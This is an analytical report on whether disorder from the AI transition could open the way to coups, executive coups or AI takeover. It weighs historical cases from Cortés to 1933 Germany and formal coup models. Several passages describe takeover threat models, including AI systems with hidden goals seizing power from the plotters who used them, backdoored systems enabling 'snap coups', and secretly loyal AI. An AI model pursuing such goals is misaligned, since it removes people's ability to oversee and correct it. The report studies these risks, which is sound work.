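# Could the AI transition create the disorder that seizures of power depend on?

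## What does it mean to say that the AI transition could open the way to a seizure of power?

The AI transition is the period in which AI takes over much of the work people now do, including work in government and the military. Some researchers worry that fast change will throw courts, armies and markets into confusion, and that a small group of people, or an AI system, could take control of a country while the confusion lasts. Other researchers expect the change to come slowly enough for institutions to keep up.

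A *seizure of power* is any illegitimate taking of control over a state or a larger territory, whether by people, AI systems or both. *Institutional disorder* means that courts, legislatures, armies, regulators and markets cannot do their normal work or cannot agree on who is in charge. Even a prosperous country is in disorder if two people claim to be president and the generals disagree about which of them to obey. Hardship alone is not disorder, so a country with 20 percent unemployment and working courts does not meet the definition.

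### Standing access and openings

Suppose a night cleaner at a jeweller's has a key to the shop and knows the alarm code. These are part of the cleaner's *standing access*, meaning the permissions, tools and positions that an actor holds in ordinary times. One night a water main bursts, the power fails, the cameras go dark and the guard runs next door to help. This creates an *opening*, a temporary situation in which an attempt is more likely to succeed than in ordinary times, even though the cleaner's access hasn't changed. The owner can limit standing access by handing out fewer keys, but protecting against openings takes other precautions, such as buying a generator and hiring a second guard.

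Chile is a political example. In 1970 a group of officers tried to keep Salvador Allende, a socialist who had just won the presidential election, from taking office. Their attempt to kidnap the army's commander, René Schneider, fatally wounded him, and Congress confirmed Allende anyway. On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew Allende. They had had the weapons and the chain of command in 1970 too, but the country had changed since then. Prices had more than tripled in a year. Truck owners had gone on strike and disrupted supplies, and the lower house of Congress had accused the government of breaking the constitution. Carlos Prats, the commander who had kept to Schneider's rule that the army stays out of politics, had resigned.

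The coup ended 46 years of democratic rule, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). It came six months after Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote from 36 percent in 1970 to 44 percent, so neither a long democratic record nor growing electoral support protected the government. The case illustrates the distinction, but historians still argue over how much the economic crisis mattered compared with the officers' own politics and US hostility.

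Some openings are created deliberately. The US government, for example, funded some of the opposition to Allende. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar imagine a future equivalent in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. In one of their scenarios, a head of state uses AI to attack the country's own critical infrastructure, a foreign power gets the blame, and the head of state invokes emergency powers.

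Disorder can also give AI systems standing access to information and authority. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of war between great powers. It suggests that after years of fighting, a fragile state may have too few capable officials left, and its government may use AI systems to fill roles in intelligence, coordination and decision-making. The systems may then keep their information and authority after the emergency passes. Kempkey and colleagues rate this as plausible but dependent on context, and they call their whole analysis of lost control over AI the most speculative part of the study. They also note that the effect could reverse if AI helps officials instead of replacing them and people keep the ability to step in. Forethought similarly worries that leaders of richer states might rush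 AI systems into service with very little oversight during a war, a pandemic or a political crisis.

### Kinds of seizure

A *coup* is a sudden, illegal removal of a government by soldiers or other insiders. Forethought, using a standard dataset, counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A coup can succeed with a tiny force, as in 1967, when sixty troops deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey, now Benin. A force that small can succeed only if the rest of the army stays out of it, which is one reason the situation around a plot matters as well as the plotters' weapons.

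In an *executive coup*, which some political scientists call an autocoup, a leader already in office removes the limits on that office. In *democratic backsliding*, an elected government gradually weakens elections and the checks on its power, which may or may not end in an executive coup. Democracies now erode more often through leaders expanding their own power in these ways than through classic coups, according to the literature that *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on. An *AI takeover* is a seizure of power by AI systems acting against the wishes of the people responsible for them.

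These categories are harder to separate in practice than in their definitions. Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues (2022), in *Forum*, examined whether the 2021 attack on the US Capitol was a coup at all. A seizure of power by people can also turn into one by AI. Forethought considers a case in which plotters misjudge the real goals of the AI systems they use. The coup succeeds for a while, and then the AI systems take power from the plotters.

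Different kinds of seizure of power would exploit different kinds of disorder. Soldiers staging a coup may need only a few hours of confusion about who commands the capital. An elected leader dismantling the courts needs a crisis that lasts long enough to justify extending emergency powers and to keep the public patient.

### The argument in five steps

Put in order, the case for worry runs like this:

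1. Many past seizures of power needed institutional disorder.
2. The AI transition will cause disorder of the relevant kind.
3. It will do so before institutions adapt.
4. Some actor will then be able and willing to use the opening.
5. The result could be permanent.

The historical claim supplies the reason for thinking that disorder matters at all. The other four claims form a chain, so their combined probability falls quickly with each step. A reader who gives each of the four a 70 percent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, ends up with a 24 percent chance of a lasting seizure by this route. At 30 percent each, the chance is under 1 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how modest disagreements about each step can lead to an enormous disagreement about the conclusion.

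**Past seizures of power needed disorder.** A common example is Francisco Pizarro's conquest of an Inca empire already torn by civil war. The claim fails if the winners would have won in calm times too. It also weakens if disorder is so common in history that some of it would precede almost any event. But the argument still works if disorder wasn't strictly needed and only made seizures much more likely.

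**AI will cause the relevant kind of disorder.** This step requires shocks that stop institutions from working or split them over who is in charge. Predictions of disorder in general are easy to find. VandeHei (2026), in *Chain-reaction chaos threatens to unleash new risks on the world*, thinks it likely that "society-level disruptions" will arrive between now and 2028, with one shock setting off others. The examples include cyberattacks and a partial collapse of the AI investment boom. Goldman Sachs expects debt to fund about a third of the largest technology companies' AI spending this year. But a stock market crash or a week of dead websites can leave every judge and general in place, in which case this step fails. It would also fail if AI made governments better at their jobs. Forethought expects cheap AI labour to increase what states can do, and lists this as a danger because a leader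 could use the extra capacity to watch opponents and prosecute them selectively. A state can therefore become less chaotic and easier to abuse at the same time, which would support a worry about backsliding but weaken this argument.

**Disorder will come before institutions adapt.** Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks. This is evidence of a current gap, but only in one sector of one country. For the step to hold, the institutions that guard against seizures of power must have similar gaps that last until the disorder arrives. The step fails if the disruption is slow or if institutions keep up with it, perhaps by using AI themselves.

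**Someone will be able and willing.** Disorder affects plotters as well as defenders. A general whose own units have stopped answering is badly placed to stage a coup. There is some statistical evidence about willingness. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a study of coups and autocoups, reports that the expected chance of success significantly affects whether anyone attempts a coup. If so, an opening should attract attempts that nobody would have made in a normal year. Forethought likewise suspects that many powerful people are opportunists, who would act only if they happened to be in a position to succeed. An AI system would need a goal that its operators do not share, and enough access to pursue it. The step fails if everyone with the means stays loyal, or if the disorder that distracts the defenders also disables the attackers.

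**The result could be permanent.** This claim has the least historical support. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports that leaders who came to power through coups had significantly shorter tenures and a higher risk of removal than leaders who extended their rule through autocoups. The argument for permanence therefore has to be that AI removes whatever used to bring such rulers down. Forethought argues that past dictators depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who could desert them, while a ruler with AI systems in those jobs could do without even close allies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents an economic version of the argument, in which countries or companies at the technological frontier might turn a temporary lead into lasting dominance, for instance by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or shaping regulation to suit themselves.

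All this assumes AI far more capable than today's, and even then the case for a permanent seizure is incomplete. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, because one must also explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. Rival states, internal rivals and a ruler's death have all undone seizures before, and if any of them would still work, the claim of permanence fails. Even a seizure that lasted ten years would be bad enough that the first four steps deserve attention, whatever one thinks of the fifth.

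### Who makes the argument and who rejects it

The parts of this chain appear in print, though often as side remarks in works about something else. The clearest statement is a short passage headed "Creating turmoil" in the Forethought study, where Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar list four ways in which AI may disrupt society: job losses, sharper geopolitical competition, new and highly polarising issues such as whether AI systems should have rights, and new catastrophic risks from misuse of AI or loss of control over it. They say such upheaval is linked to higher risks of both coups and backsliding. They cite a book in which Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman connect backsliding with polarisation, crises and inequality, and a statistical study in which Martin Gassebner, Jerg Gutmann and Stefan Voigt found a robust connection between coups and political instability.

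The passage is two sentences long, and most of the study is about other things. Its citations concern what upheaval does to politics, so they give less support to the claim that AI will produce upheaval on the necessary scale. That claim is a forecast, and it rests partly on the three researchers' expectation that AI will eventually outperform people at virtually everything. *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, a forum post presenting an early index of how vulnerable different countries are, starts from a similar path, in which AI replaces workers, inequality grows, and states come to depend less on broad income taxes.

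A second statement comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which models what happens when AI speeds up AI research. By the paper's rough estimate, this process is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. The paper mentions that if research did accelerate, legal frameworks and democratic procedures might lag behind, and political elites might enjoy "a temporary spike in *de facto* power", which they could use to capture institutions. De facto power is power that comes from force, wealth or the ability to organise, whatever the law says. The remark is brief, and the models of research productivity do not imply it. But it adds a route to a seizure of power that requires no riots or job losses. An opening could appear even if the courts worked as well as ever, because the people they are supposed to restrain would suddenly be stronger.

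Others expect no such sudden jump. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades, because new methods have to become products and people then have to adopt them. That would give institutions time to adapt. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still expects human and organisational change to set the pace. It describes institutions as a source of stability in a turbulent period, but says they need serious reform.

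### Two claims that are easy to confuse with this one

Some writers think that AI will be so powerful that whoever controls it could seize power without any disorder to exploit. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes "snap coups", in which the person controlling a superintelligent system, possibly an engineer who had planted a hidden backdoor, could subvert any political or military authority. Much of the Forethought study also fits this view, since AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties and exclusive access to the best systems could all threaten a stable democracy. If an attempt would succeed even in a quiet year, the danger comes from the plotter's ongoing access to AI, and calmer politics would do little to reduce it. The argument from disorder is strongest for AI that can help a plotter but is too weak to defeat a functioning state,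 and nobody knows how long AI would stay in that range.

The other claim concerns what researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which no one seizes power but people lose influence bit by bit as they hand more decisions to AI. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* describes one institutional form of it, in which officials still sign the orders but machine-run infrastructure determines which policies are feasible. Every step might be legal, and the process could happen in a country that never went through a crisis.

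## Did past seizures of power depend on disorder?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, started a long debate about this question with *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), an essay for the research group AI Impacts. The essay disputes the assumption that an AI system could take over only if it was stronger than the rest of the world combined. The three conquerors in the title started with a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources, and the essay concludes that a modest edge in technology and strategy was enough. If that is right, the first step of the argument from disorder is doubtful, because a capable attacker would not need to wait for a crisis.

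### Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean

Hernán Cortés landed at Veracruz, Mexico, in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, with perhaps 200,000 in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. On the way inland, Cortés allied with Tlaxcala, a city long at war with the Aztecs. By Kokotajlo's account, Cortés entered the capital as a guest, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him for some months. In the summer of 1520 the city's people rose up and drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. The Spaniards recovered in Tlaxcala, helped raise a wider revolt and came back. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards for the final assault in May 1521, or about 1 percent of his army. The rest were between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors, and they faced 80,000 to 300,000 defenders.

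Francisco Pizarro had even fewer men, 168, when he reached Inca territory in 1532. The emperor Huayna Capac had died about five years earlier, his heir had died soon afterwards, and two other sons, Atahualpa and Huáscar, had fought a civil war for the throne, which Atahualpa had just won. Pizarro asked for a meeting, ambushed Atahualpa's retinue, captured him and used him to give orders to the empire. In 1533 the Spaniards killed Atahualpa and took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of Inca factions. A puppet ruler, Manco Inca, later rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake the city. Spanish control was not complete until 1572.

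Afonso de Albuquerque, by contrast, mostly wanted harbours and left the large empires behind them standing, although one of his targets, Malacca, was an independent state. In 1506 he helped the king of Portugal plan to capture the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, and by 1513 he held several of the most important. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles the other side had more cannons. Kokotajlo stresses that neither plague nor civil war played any part. Local quarrels did play a part. At Goa, for example, a Hindu sea captain named Timoji urged Afonso to attack and joined in. Afonso's career shows that a small force can take a rich city without any breakdown beforehand, but it is much weaker evidence about taking an empire.

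### The argument over disease

Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, replied that the essay had missed the main cause, which was European disease. He took books such as Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* to show that disease had already broken the American societies, and that technology and strategy had added relatively little. He pointed to Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases. Europeans conquered little of Africa until the late nineteenth century, even though many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs or the Incas.

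Kokotajlo argued that disease did not help Afonso, and that in the Americas it could not have cut the defenders' strength by more than about 90 percent. Suppose the conquests seemed to show that a small force can normally take over a region 10,000 times its size. After allowing for a 90 percent cut, they would still show that it can take over a region 1,000 times its size in times of chaos, which Kokotajlo thought was almost as striking.

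Barnett thought this arithmetic was wrong. If nine people in ten die, the state keeps less than a tenth of its former power, because the chain of command has gone and nobody knows whose orders count. Another commenter suggested that Barnett must mean a loss of power of something like 99.9 percent. That would reduce the mismatch of 10,000 to 1 to only 10 to 1, and a victory by men with horses and steel would not be very surprising.

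Barnett also complained that the amended lesson was close to trivial. He thought it obvious that an organised group can take over a society in complete disarray, and questioned why we should expect AI to arrive in such a society. Kokotajlo replied that the disarray required was quite ordinary. Cortés and Pizarro needed local factions willing to ally with an outsider against the ruling power, and civil wars, rebellions and wars between great powers regularly produce such factions. Still, he added a caveat to the essay's conclusion: "In times of chaos & disruption, at least."

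Before reading further history, he wrote down predictions about what he would find, with probabilities. He tested them against William Prescott's 1840s account of the two conquests and later posted his verdicts in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. He decided that without smallpox Cortés would have had a better than 10 percent chance of winning, and possibly better than 50 percent. He also decided that disease had mattered in Peru mainly by reducing the number of troops and setting off the civil war. After reading three long history books, he withdrew the caveat and declared his original claims correct.

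### What the historical evidence supports

Both sides of the exchange were arguing about a number that is wrong for the years in question. In *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, McCaa (1995) compared Spanish and Indigenous accounts of the 1520 epidemic and concluded that it killed fewer than half the people of central Mexico, though far more than smallpox killed in Europe at the time. The highest well-known population estimates, by Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah, fall by a third, from 25.2 million in 1518 to 16.8 million in 1532. They show a loss of about 90 percent only by 1568, almost half a century after Tenochtitlan fell. Other scholars start from totals as low as 4.5 million, so none of these figures is firm.

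Barnett was closer to the truth about the chain of command. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in September or October 1520. Cuitlahuac, the ruler who had led the fighting against the Spaniards that summer, died of it after eighty days on the throne. New Aztec rulers normally secured the loyalty of subject towns by raiding them, but his young successor had no chance to. Cortés meanwhile won the towns over one at a time, often by diplomacy, and McCaa quotes a military history that calls his victory "more political than military". Smallpox also killed leaders on Cortés's side, including Maxixcatzin, the Tlaxcalan who had persuaded his people to stand by the Spaniards after their defeat, but by then the alliance was secure.

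Some scholars, including Lovell (2020) in *Columbus and COVID-19*, still attribute the fall of Tenochtitlan primarily to smallpox. Lovell quotes an Aztec account of people who starved in their beds because everyone else was too sick to feed them. Tlaxcala allied with the Spanish the year before the epidemic, which counts against the strongest version of this view. But nobody knows whether the alliance could have beaten a healthy city, and its disastrous defeat before smallpox reached the capital is a reason to doubt that it could.

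Peru's civil war is well documented, but *Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2013) calls the written evidence for smallpox in the region before 1558 "thin and contradictory". Genetic evidence has not settled the question. Researchers recently found smallpox DNA in two of 13 people buried at an Inca-period site in northern Chile, according to CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA*. But those two people died between 1492 and 1631 (Archaeology, *Smallpox Virus Detected in Inca Remains Came From Europe*, 2026), so they may have caught the virus long after Pizarro landed. Whether or not it was smallpox, some disease probably killed Huayna Capac. His death and his heir's left the throne open. Pizarro then allied himself with Atahualpa's opponents while conquered provinces were in revolt, according to CIDRAP.

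The withdrawal of the caveat therefore looks too hasty. For Peru, Kokotajlo had predicted that Pizarro would have done just as well against a naturally smaller population, provided that a bloody civil war had still happened. Confirming that prediction shows that the number of deaths was unimportant, but it leaves the civil war as important as before, and a civil war is a clear case of chaos. For Mexico, a chance of victory above 10 percent without smallpox is compatible with smallpox having made victory several times likelier, which would be enough for it to count as an opening.

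Kokotajlo's sources are also a problem. His estimate of Cortés's chances rests partly on the idea that Cortés governed Mexico through a captive emperor before the epidemic. That idea deserves some suspicion, because Dyck (2024) says many older histories do little more than rework Cortés's own letters, and McCaa describes those letters as briefs written to win over the Spanish king. Dyck's paper, *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books by historians who have been trying to get away from Prescott's picture of resourceful Europeans acting on passive empires. When a commenter recommended newer work, Kokotajlo answered that those books looked more tendentious than Prescott. That may be true of some of them, but they draw on Indigenous-language sources that Prescott did not use.

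In the newer histories, the few hundred Spaniards once credited with beating huge armies joined wars that local peoples were fighting for their own reasons. Stefan Rinke, one of the historians Dyck reviews, treats the capture of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger Mesoamerican war. Dos Santos similarly argues that the Tlaxcalans, Cañaris, Huancas and others who helped bring down the Aztecs and Incas had their own political aims and came out of the wars stronger, at least for a time.

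Kokotajlo's later thinking fits this fairly well. In a talk published as *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes takeover as "a diplomatic process", in which a contender persuades people to obey, wins a fight, gains allies and uses them in the next fight. Some military historians would object that he still underrates the equipment, because they think horses, steel and disciplined formations gave almost any Old World army an overwhelming advantage in the Americas. But Kokotajlo notes that the Spaniards came close to annihilation several times and that many swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth. If the historians are right, though, the conquests are poor evidence for his claim that a small edge is enough.

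The essay's claim that counting soldiers and money is a bad way to predict who will win still holds, because an attacker can recruit most of its army from the defender's enemies. Its point about factions also holds, but a state can have hostile factions without being in disorder. Tlaxcala's hostility to the Aztecs was a normal feature of Mexican politics in 1519. The Aztec army and government were working, and everyone knew who was emperor. There was no institutional disorder in this report's sense until the Spaniards had seized one ruler and smallpox had killed the next. In Peru, by contrast, the disorder came before the conquest. If an attacker needs only a discontented faction, most states are vulnerable most of the time, and a turbulent AI transition would add less to the danger than the argument from disorder implies.

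### Russia in 1917

Cortés and Pizarro came from outside, but most of the people who might use AI to seize a state would already be inside it, so the Bolshevik seizure of power in Russia is a closer parallel. Strikes and a mutiny in the capital, Petrograd, forced the tsar to abdicate in March 1917, after nearly three years of war. Two bodies then claimed authority. The Provisional Government controlled the ministries, while the Petrograd Soviet, a council of workers' and soldiers' deputies, had the loyalty of the troops. The Soviet told soldiers to obey the government's military orders only when these did not conflict with its own. This was institutional disorder, because an army of millions had no agreed commander.

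Petrograd had the same disorder in July, when armed soldiers, sailors and workers filled the streets under Bolshevik slogans, but they failed. The moderate socialists who led the Soviet refused to take power, the government brought in loyal troops from the front, and Vladimir Lenin, the Bolshevik leader, fled to Finland.

Between July and November, several people made choices that changed the balance of power. The government had already launched a disastrous offensive, and it put off elections to the assembly that was supposed to settle the country's future. General Lavr Kornilov, the army's commander, sent troops towards the capital. Alexander Kerensky, the prime minister, turned to the Soviet for help against him, and armed Bolshevik workers were among those who responded. The Bolsheviks soon won a majority in the Petrograd Soviet. Lenin had to persuade his own party to attempt an uprising,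 and two of the twelve members at the decisive committee meeting voted against it.

Most of the capital's garrison stayed out of the uprising on 6 and 7 November, leaving a few cadets, Cossacks and members of a women's battalion to defend the Winter Palace. Disorder explains this absence of defenders better than anything the plotters did, but it does not explain why it was the Bolsheviks who benefited. Alexander Rabinowitch, in *The Bolsheviks Come to Power* (1976), gives much of the credit to their support among workers and soldiers and to a party organisation that was open and flexible, not the disciplined conspiracy of legend. That support was limited, however, and the Bolsheviks won about a quarter of the vote in the national election a few weeks later. In January 1918 they shut down the new assembly after a single session, and they then had to win a civil war to keep power.

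### Germany in 1923 and 1933

German unemployment reached about six million in early 1932, and the economic slump greatly helped Adolf Hitler's Nazi party. Its share of the vote rose from 2.6 percent in 1928 to 18.3 percent in 1930 and 37.3 percent in July 1932. Parliament largely stopped legislating. In 1932 it passed five laws, while President Paul von Hindenburg issued about sixty emergency decrees.

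Yet a handful of conservatives, not the slump, put Hitler in office. He never won a majority in a free election, and in November 1932 his party's vote fell to 33.1 percent. Hindenburg and his advisers had chosen in 1930 to govern by decree, and when parliament rejected one of the decrees, they called an election two years early, in the middle of the slump. In January 1933 the former chancellor Franz von Papen, who wanted to return to power, negotiated a cabinet with Hitler at its head and only two other Nazis in it. Papen thought the conservatives could control Hitler. Henry Ashby Turner argues in *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* (1996) that even in that last month the outcome depended on a few men's decisions and could easily have been different.

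Disorder and choice are hard to separate here, because neither would have been enough alone. Papen would have had no reason to bargain with the leader of a party that polled 2.6 percent. And a third of the vote would not have made Hitler chancellor if Hindenburg had kept refusing him, as he had in August and November 1932. Hitler's government then used a crisis to help turn his legal appointment into an executive coup in less than two months. The parliament building burned on the night of 27 February 1933, and the next day Hindenburg signed a decree suspending civil liberties. In March, with the Communist deputies in custody or in hiding, parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let the cabinet make laws without it.

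Ten years earlier, Germany had gone through arguably worse disorder without a seizure of power. In 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, the country's industrial heartland. The German government printed money to support resistance there, and by November a US dollar cost 4.2 trillion marks. Separatists proclaimed a republic in the Rhineland, Communists rose in Hamburg, and the leaders of Bavaria openly defied Berlin. On 9 November Hitler marched through Munich with about 2,000 men to try to seize power, but the attempt collapsed after the police opened fire.

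That night President Friedrich Ebert had given emergency powers over the whole country to General Hans von Seeckt, the head of the army, who disliked the republic. Seeckt was the only man who already had the means to set up a dictatorship, but he chose not to, and he gave the powers back early in 1924, after a new currency had ended the inflation. By any measure of upheaval, 1923 was a good time to seize power, and Hitler failed because the Bavarian police and army commanders decided to stop him. In 1933 the men with comparable power chose to let him into government, and he went on to destroy the republic.

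### Bengal and Japan

A small force can also win power over a large state that is still more or less in order. At Plassey in June 1757, Robert Clive of the East India Company had about 3,000 men against roughly 50,000 under Siraj ud-Daulah, the ruler of Bengal. Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's senior commanders, had already agreed with Clive to change sides in return for the throne, and he and other conspirators kept most of the army out of the battle. The Company lost about twenty men. Mir Jafar became ruler, the Company received enormous payments, and within eight years it had the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

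Clive exploited the command that Mir Jafar already held in Siraj's army. Bengal did have some troubles at the time. Siraj was young, had been in power for just over a year and had beaten a cousin who also claimed the throne. He had also antagonised the leading bankers, who joined the plot. But there was no plague or civil war, the state still collected its taxes, and its army turned up for battle. A ruler who wanted to prevent a defeat like Plassey would have done better to watch his generals than to restore public order.

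Japan, by contrast, had plenty of disorder but no foreign conquest. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four American warships to demand that the country open its ports. The shogun's government, which ruled in the emperor's name, gave in, and the treaties that followed brought price rises and furious opposition. Assassins killed the government's chief minister in 1860. Western ships bombarded two Japanese ports in 1863 and 1864, and by 1868 the country was in civil war. Foreigners had factions to choose from, as Pizarro did. The French minister offered to help the last shogun, Tokugawa Yoshinobu, fight on, but Yoshinobu surrendered instead.

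Several things may explain the difference from Peru. The Japanese knew far more about the foreigners than the Incas had known about the Spanish, partly through Dutch traders, who had warned them that Perry was coming. Japan may also have escaped conquest partly because nobody seriously attempted it. The Western powers mostly wanted trade, and the United States spent four of those years fighting its own civil war.

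Japan kept its independence through a technological shock, but the shock brought down its government, and insiders who already had troops and a grievance seized power. In January 1868, soldiers from Satsuma and allied domains took control of the palace gates in Kyoto, and their leaders announced that the emperor now ruled, though in practice they ruled for him. This case fits the argument about AI better than the Spanish conquests do.

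### The trouble with choosing successful cases

Most of these examples are famous because the seizure succeeded. A list of successful seizures can show how disorder helped, but not how often disorder leads to a seizure, because it leaves out every crisis that passed without one. It can't even show that disorder raises the risk. Suppose historians study ten seizures from a record of 1,000 country-years (one country in one year) and find that eight happened during disorder.

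| Invented record | Risk in a disordered year | Risk in a calm year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 disordered years, 800 calm | 8 in 200, or 4% | 2 in 800, or 0.25% |
| 800 disordered years, 200 calm | 8 in 800, or 1% | 2 in 200, or 1% |

In the first record, disorder makes a seizure sixteen times as likely, though 96 percent of disordered years still pass without one. In the second, disorder makes no difference to the risk. The historians' finding of eight out of ten is the same in both. Kokotajlo's reply to Barnett, that the necessary disarray is common, suggests that the real record is closer to the second, so it is an odd point to use in support of the argument from disorder.

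Kokotajlo anticipated the charge of cherry-picking. He had never heard of Afonso when he began writing, but he predicted from the first two cases that there would be a third like them, and found Afonso when he looked for one. He also argued that there were few failed conquistadors to leave out, because the Americas contained no other empires as large as the Aztec and Inca ones. This is a reasonable defence of the view that these Europeans had some real advantage, since three such victories from one part of the world are unlikely to be luck. It doesn't show whether their victories depended on disorder, because the essay did not compare orderly targets with disorderly ones.

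There were more failures than the essay allows for. Afonso took part in a failed attack on Calicut in 1510 and failed to take Aden in 1513. A commenter on *Predictions questions about conquistadors* pointed out that the Portuguese achieved little in Japan and even less in China, and the Spaniards did much worse against the Maya, whose lands were already politically fragmented. When asked about failed conquistadors after his talk, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas until they died of starvation or something similar, and said this had nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too.

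Pedro de Alvarado's expedition is a particularly useful comparison because it had the same target as Pizarro's and took place during the same upheaval. Alvarado, a veteran of the war in Mexico, set out in 1534 to take the northern part of the Inca empire. Dyck recounts that he led his men and a large number of enslaved people through a disastrous crossing of the snowbound Andes and found that a rival conquistador, Diego de Almagro, had arrived first. Alvarado negotiated and went home to Guatemala. The Incas did not defeat him, so the episode is weak evidence about their strength, but it does show that an opportunity to seize power may attract several contenders, most of whom will lose.

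A fair test would track what followed every crisis, including Germany's in both 1923 and 1933, and compare the results with calm years. Political scientists have built records of this kind for coups since 1950, including failed attempts.

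## How does upheaval help a small group take power, and how much does it raise the risk?

### Waiting to see who is winning

When a coup begins, most officers have to pick a side before they know who is winning. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* builds a theory of coups around this problem, using 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000.

Singh treats a coup as what game theorists call a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do. A brigade commander who hears on the radio that a rebel general has taken the capital could face a firing squad for resisting if the other brigades join the rebels, or for joining if they stay loyal. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* stresses how hard it is for people on the ground to judge a coup's chances. If everyone expects the government to survive,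 they obey it and it survives, but if everyone expects it to fall, it falls, even if most of the army would have preferred to keep it. Plotters therefore try to bluff senior officers into thinking that most of the army has already changed sides. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook.

Officers normally assume that their colleagues will obey the government, but during disorder they can no longer be sure. When two bodies both claim the right to give orders, as in Petrograd in 1917, a small force with a convincing broadcast may be enough to take power. This is an inference from Singh's theory, which is mainly about the army itself. But the Australian Outlook review notes a strong correlation between the plotters' rank and their success, and a top general can call the other generals even in calm times.

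Confusion can also defeat the plotters. In August 1991, when the Soviet Union was in deep economic and constitutional trouble, a group that included the defence minister and the head of the KGB tried to take power. They detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. But they did not arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, and that evening the state television news showed him standing on a tank. Commanders stalled, some units went over to Yeltsin, and the coup collapsed within three days.

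### When an attempt pays

Singh's theory deals mostly with what happens once a coup has started. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, ask why anyone starts one. They model a society with a rich minority and a poor majority. In a democracy the majority taxes the rich, who can stage a coup to stop paying. But the turmoil of a coup destroys part of everyone's income while it lasts. In a recession the rich have less income to lose. Most of what they gain from avoiding taxes comes in later years, after the economy has recovered, so a recession reduces the cost of a coup much more than the gain.

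Any coup with enough backing succeeds in this model, which is unrealistic. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, describe the plotters' decision in a way that allows for failure. Combining the two approaches gives a simple rule. For a group that is thinking about seizing power, let:

- G be what success would be worth to the group;
- K be the income it would lose in the turmoil, whether it won or not;
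- L be the further loss if it failed, such as prison or exile;
- p be its chance of success.

On average, an attempt is worth pG − K − (1 − p)L. It pays when this is above zero, which is the same as saying that

p > (K + L) / (G + L).

Suppose, for illustration, that the group earns 100 a year and that power would save it 10 a year in taxes. Those future savings are worth about 100 to it today, so G is 100. A coup would destroy 30 percent of a year's income, so K is 30 in a normal year. Failure would cost another 50. An attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 53 percent. If a recession cuts the group's income by a third, K falls to 20 and the threshold falls to 47 percent. The table gives the average value of an attempt.

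| Chance of success | Normal year | Recession |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | −20 | −10 |
| 50 percent | −5 | +5 |

In this example, the attempt is worthwhile for the group if an upheaval brings both the recession and the better odds, but not if it brings only one of them.

Under the formula, upheaval would matter little if the reward for taking power were large enough. If advanced AI made power worth 400 instead of 100, the group would need only an 18 percent chance of success in a normal year and 16 percent in a recession.

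Acemoglu and Robinson say that the original model leaves out dictatorships that act against the interests of the rich, so it can't explain the Bolshevik seizure of power. It also treats the rich as a single actor, though they may disagree about a coup and need the army to carry one out.

### Promises that nobody believes

A government that sees a coup coming can try to buy the plotters off. In the example, a coup attempt during a recession is worth 5 to the plotters if it has a 50 percent chance of success, so a one-year tax cut worth 10 would prevent it. If the chance is 60 percent, the attempt is worth 20 and the same tax cut is too small. A permanent tax cut would be worth 100, which is easily enough, but the plotters have no reason to believe it would last. The majority is offering it only because the recession has made a coup attractive, and will want to raise taxes again once the economy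 recovers and the threat fades. Expecting this, the plotters attempt the coup during the recession.

Acemoglu and Robinson group democracies by what it takes to prevent a coup. In some, which they think include most rich OECD countries, the elite never gain from a coup. In others, a temporary concession is enough to prevent one. In the least stable, no concession works, and the country alternates between democracy and rule by the elite.

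In this model, deeper recessions make coups more attractive, but more frequent recessions make them less so. If recessions are common, the majority has to keep taxes low much of the time, so its promise to keep them low is more believable. By this logic, an AI transition that came as one large shock would be more dangerous than one that came as a regular series of shocks, though the model is too simple to put much weight on this.

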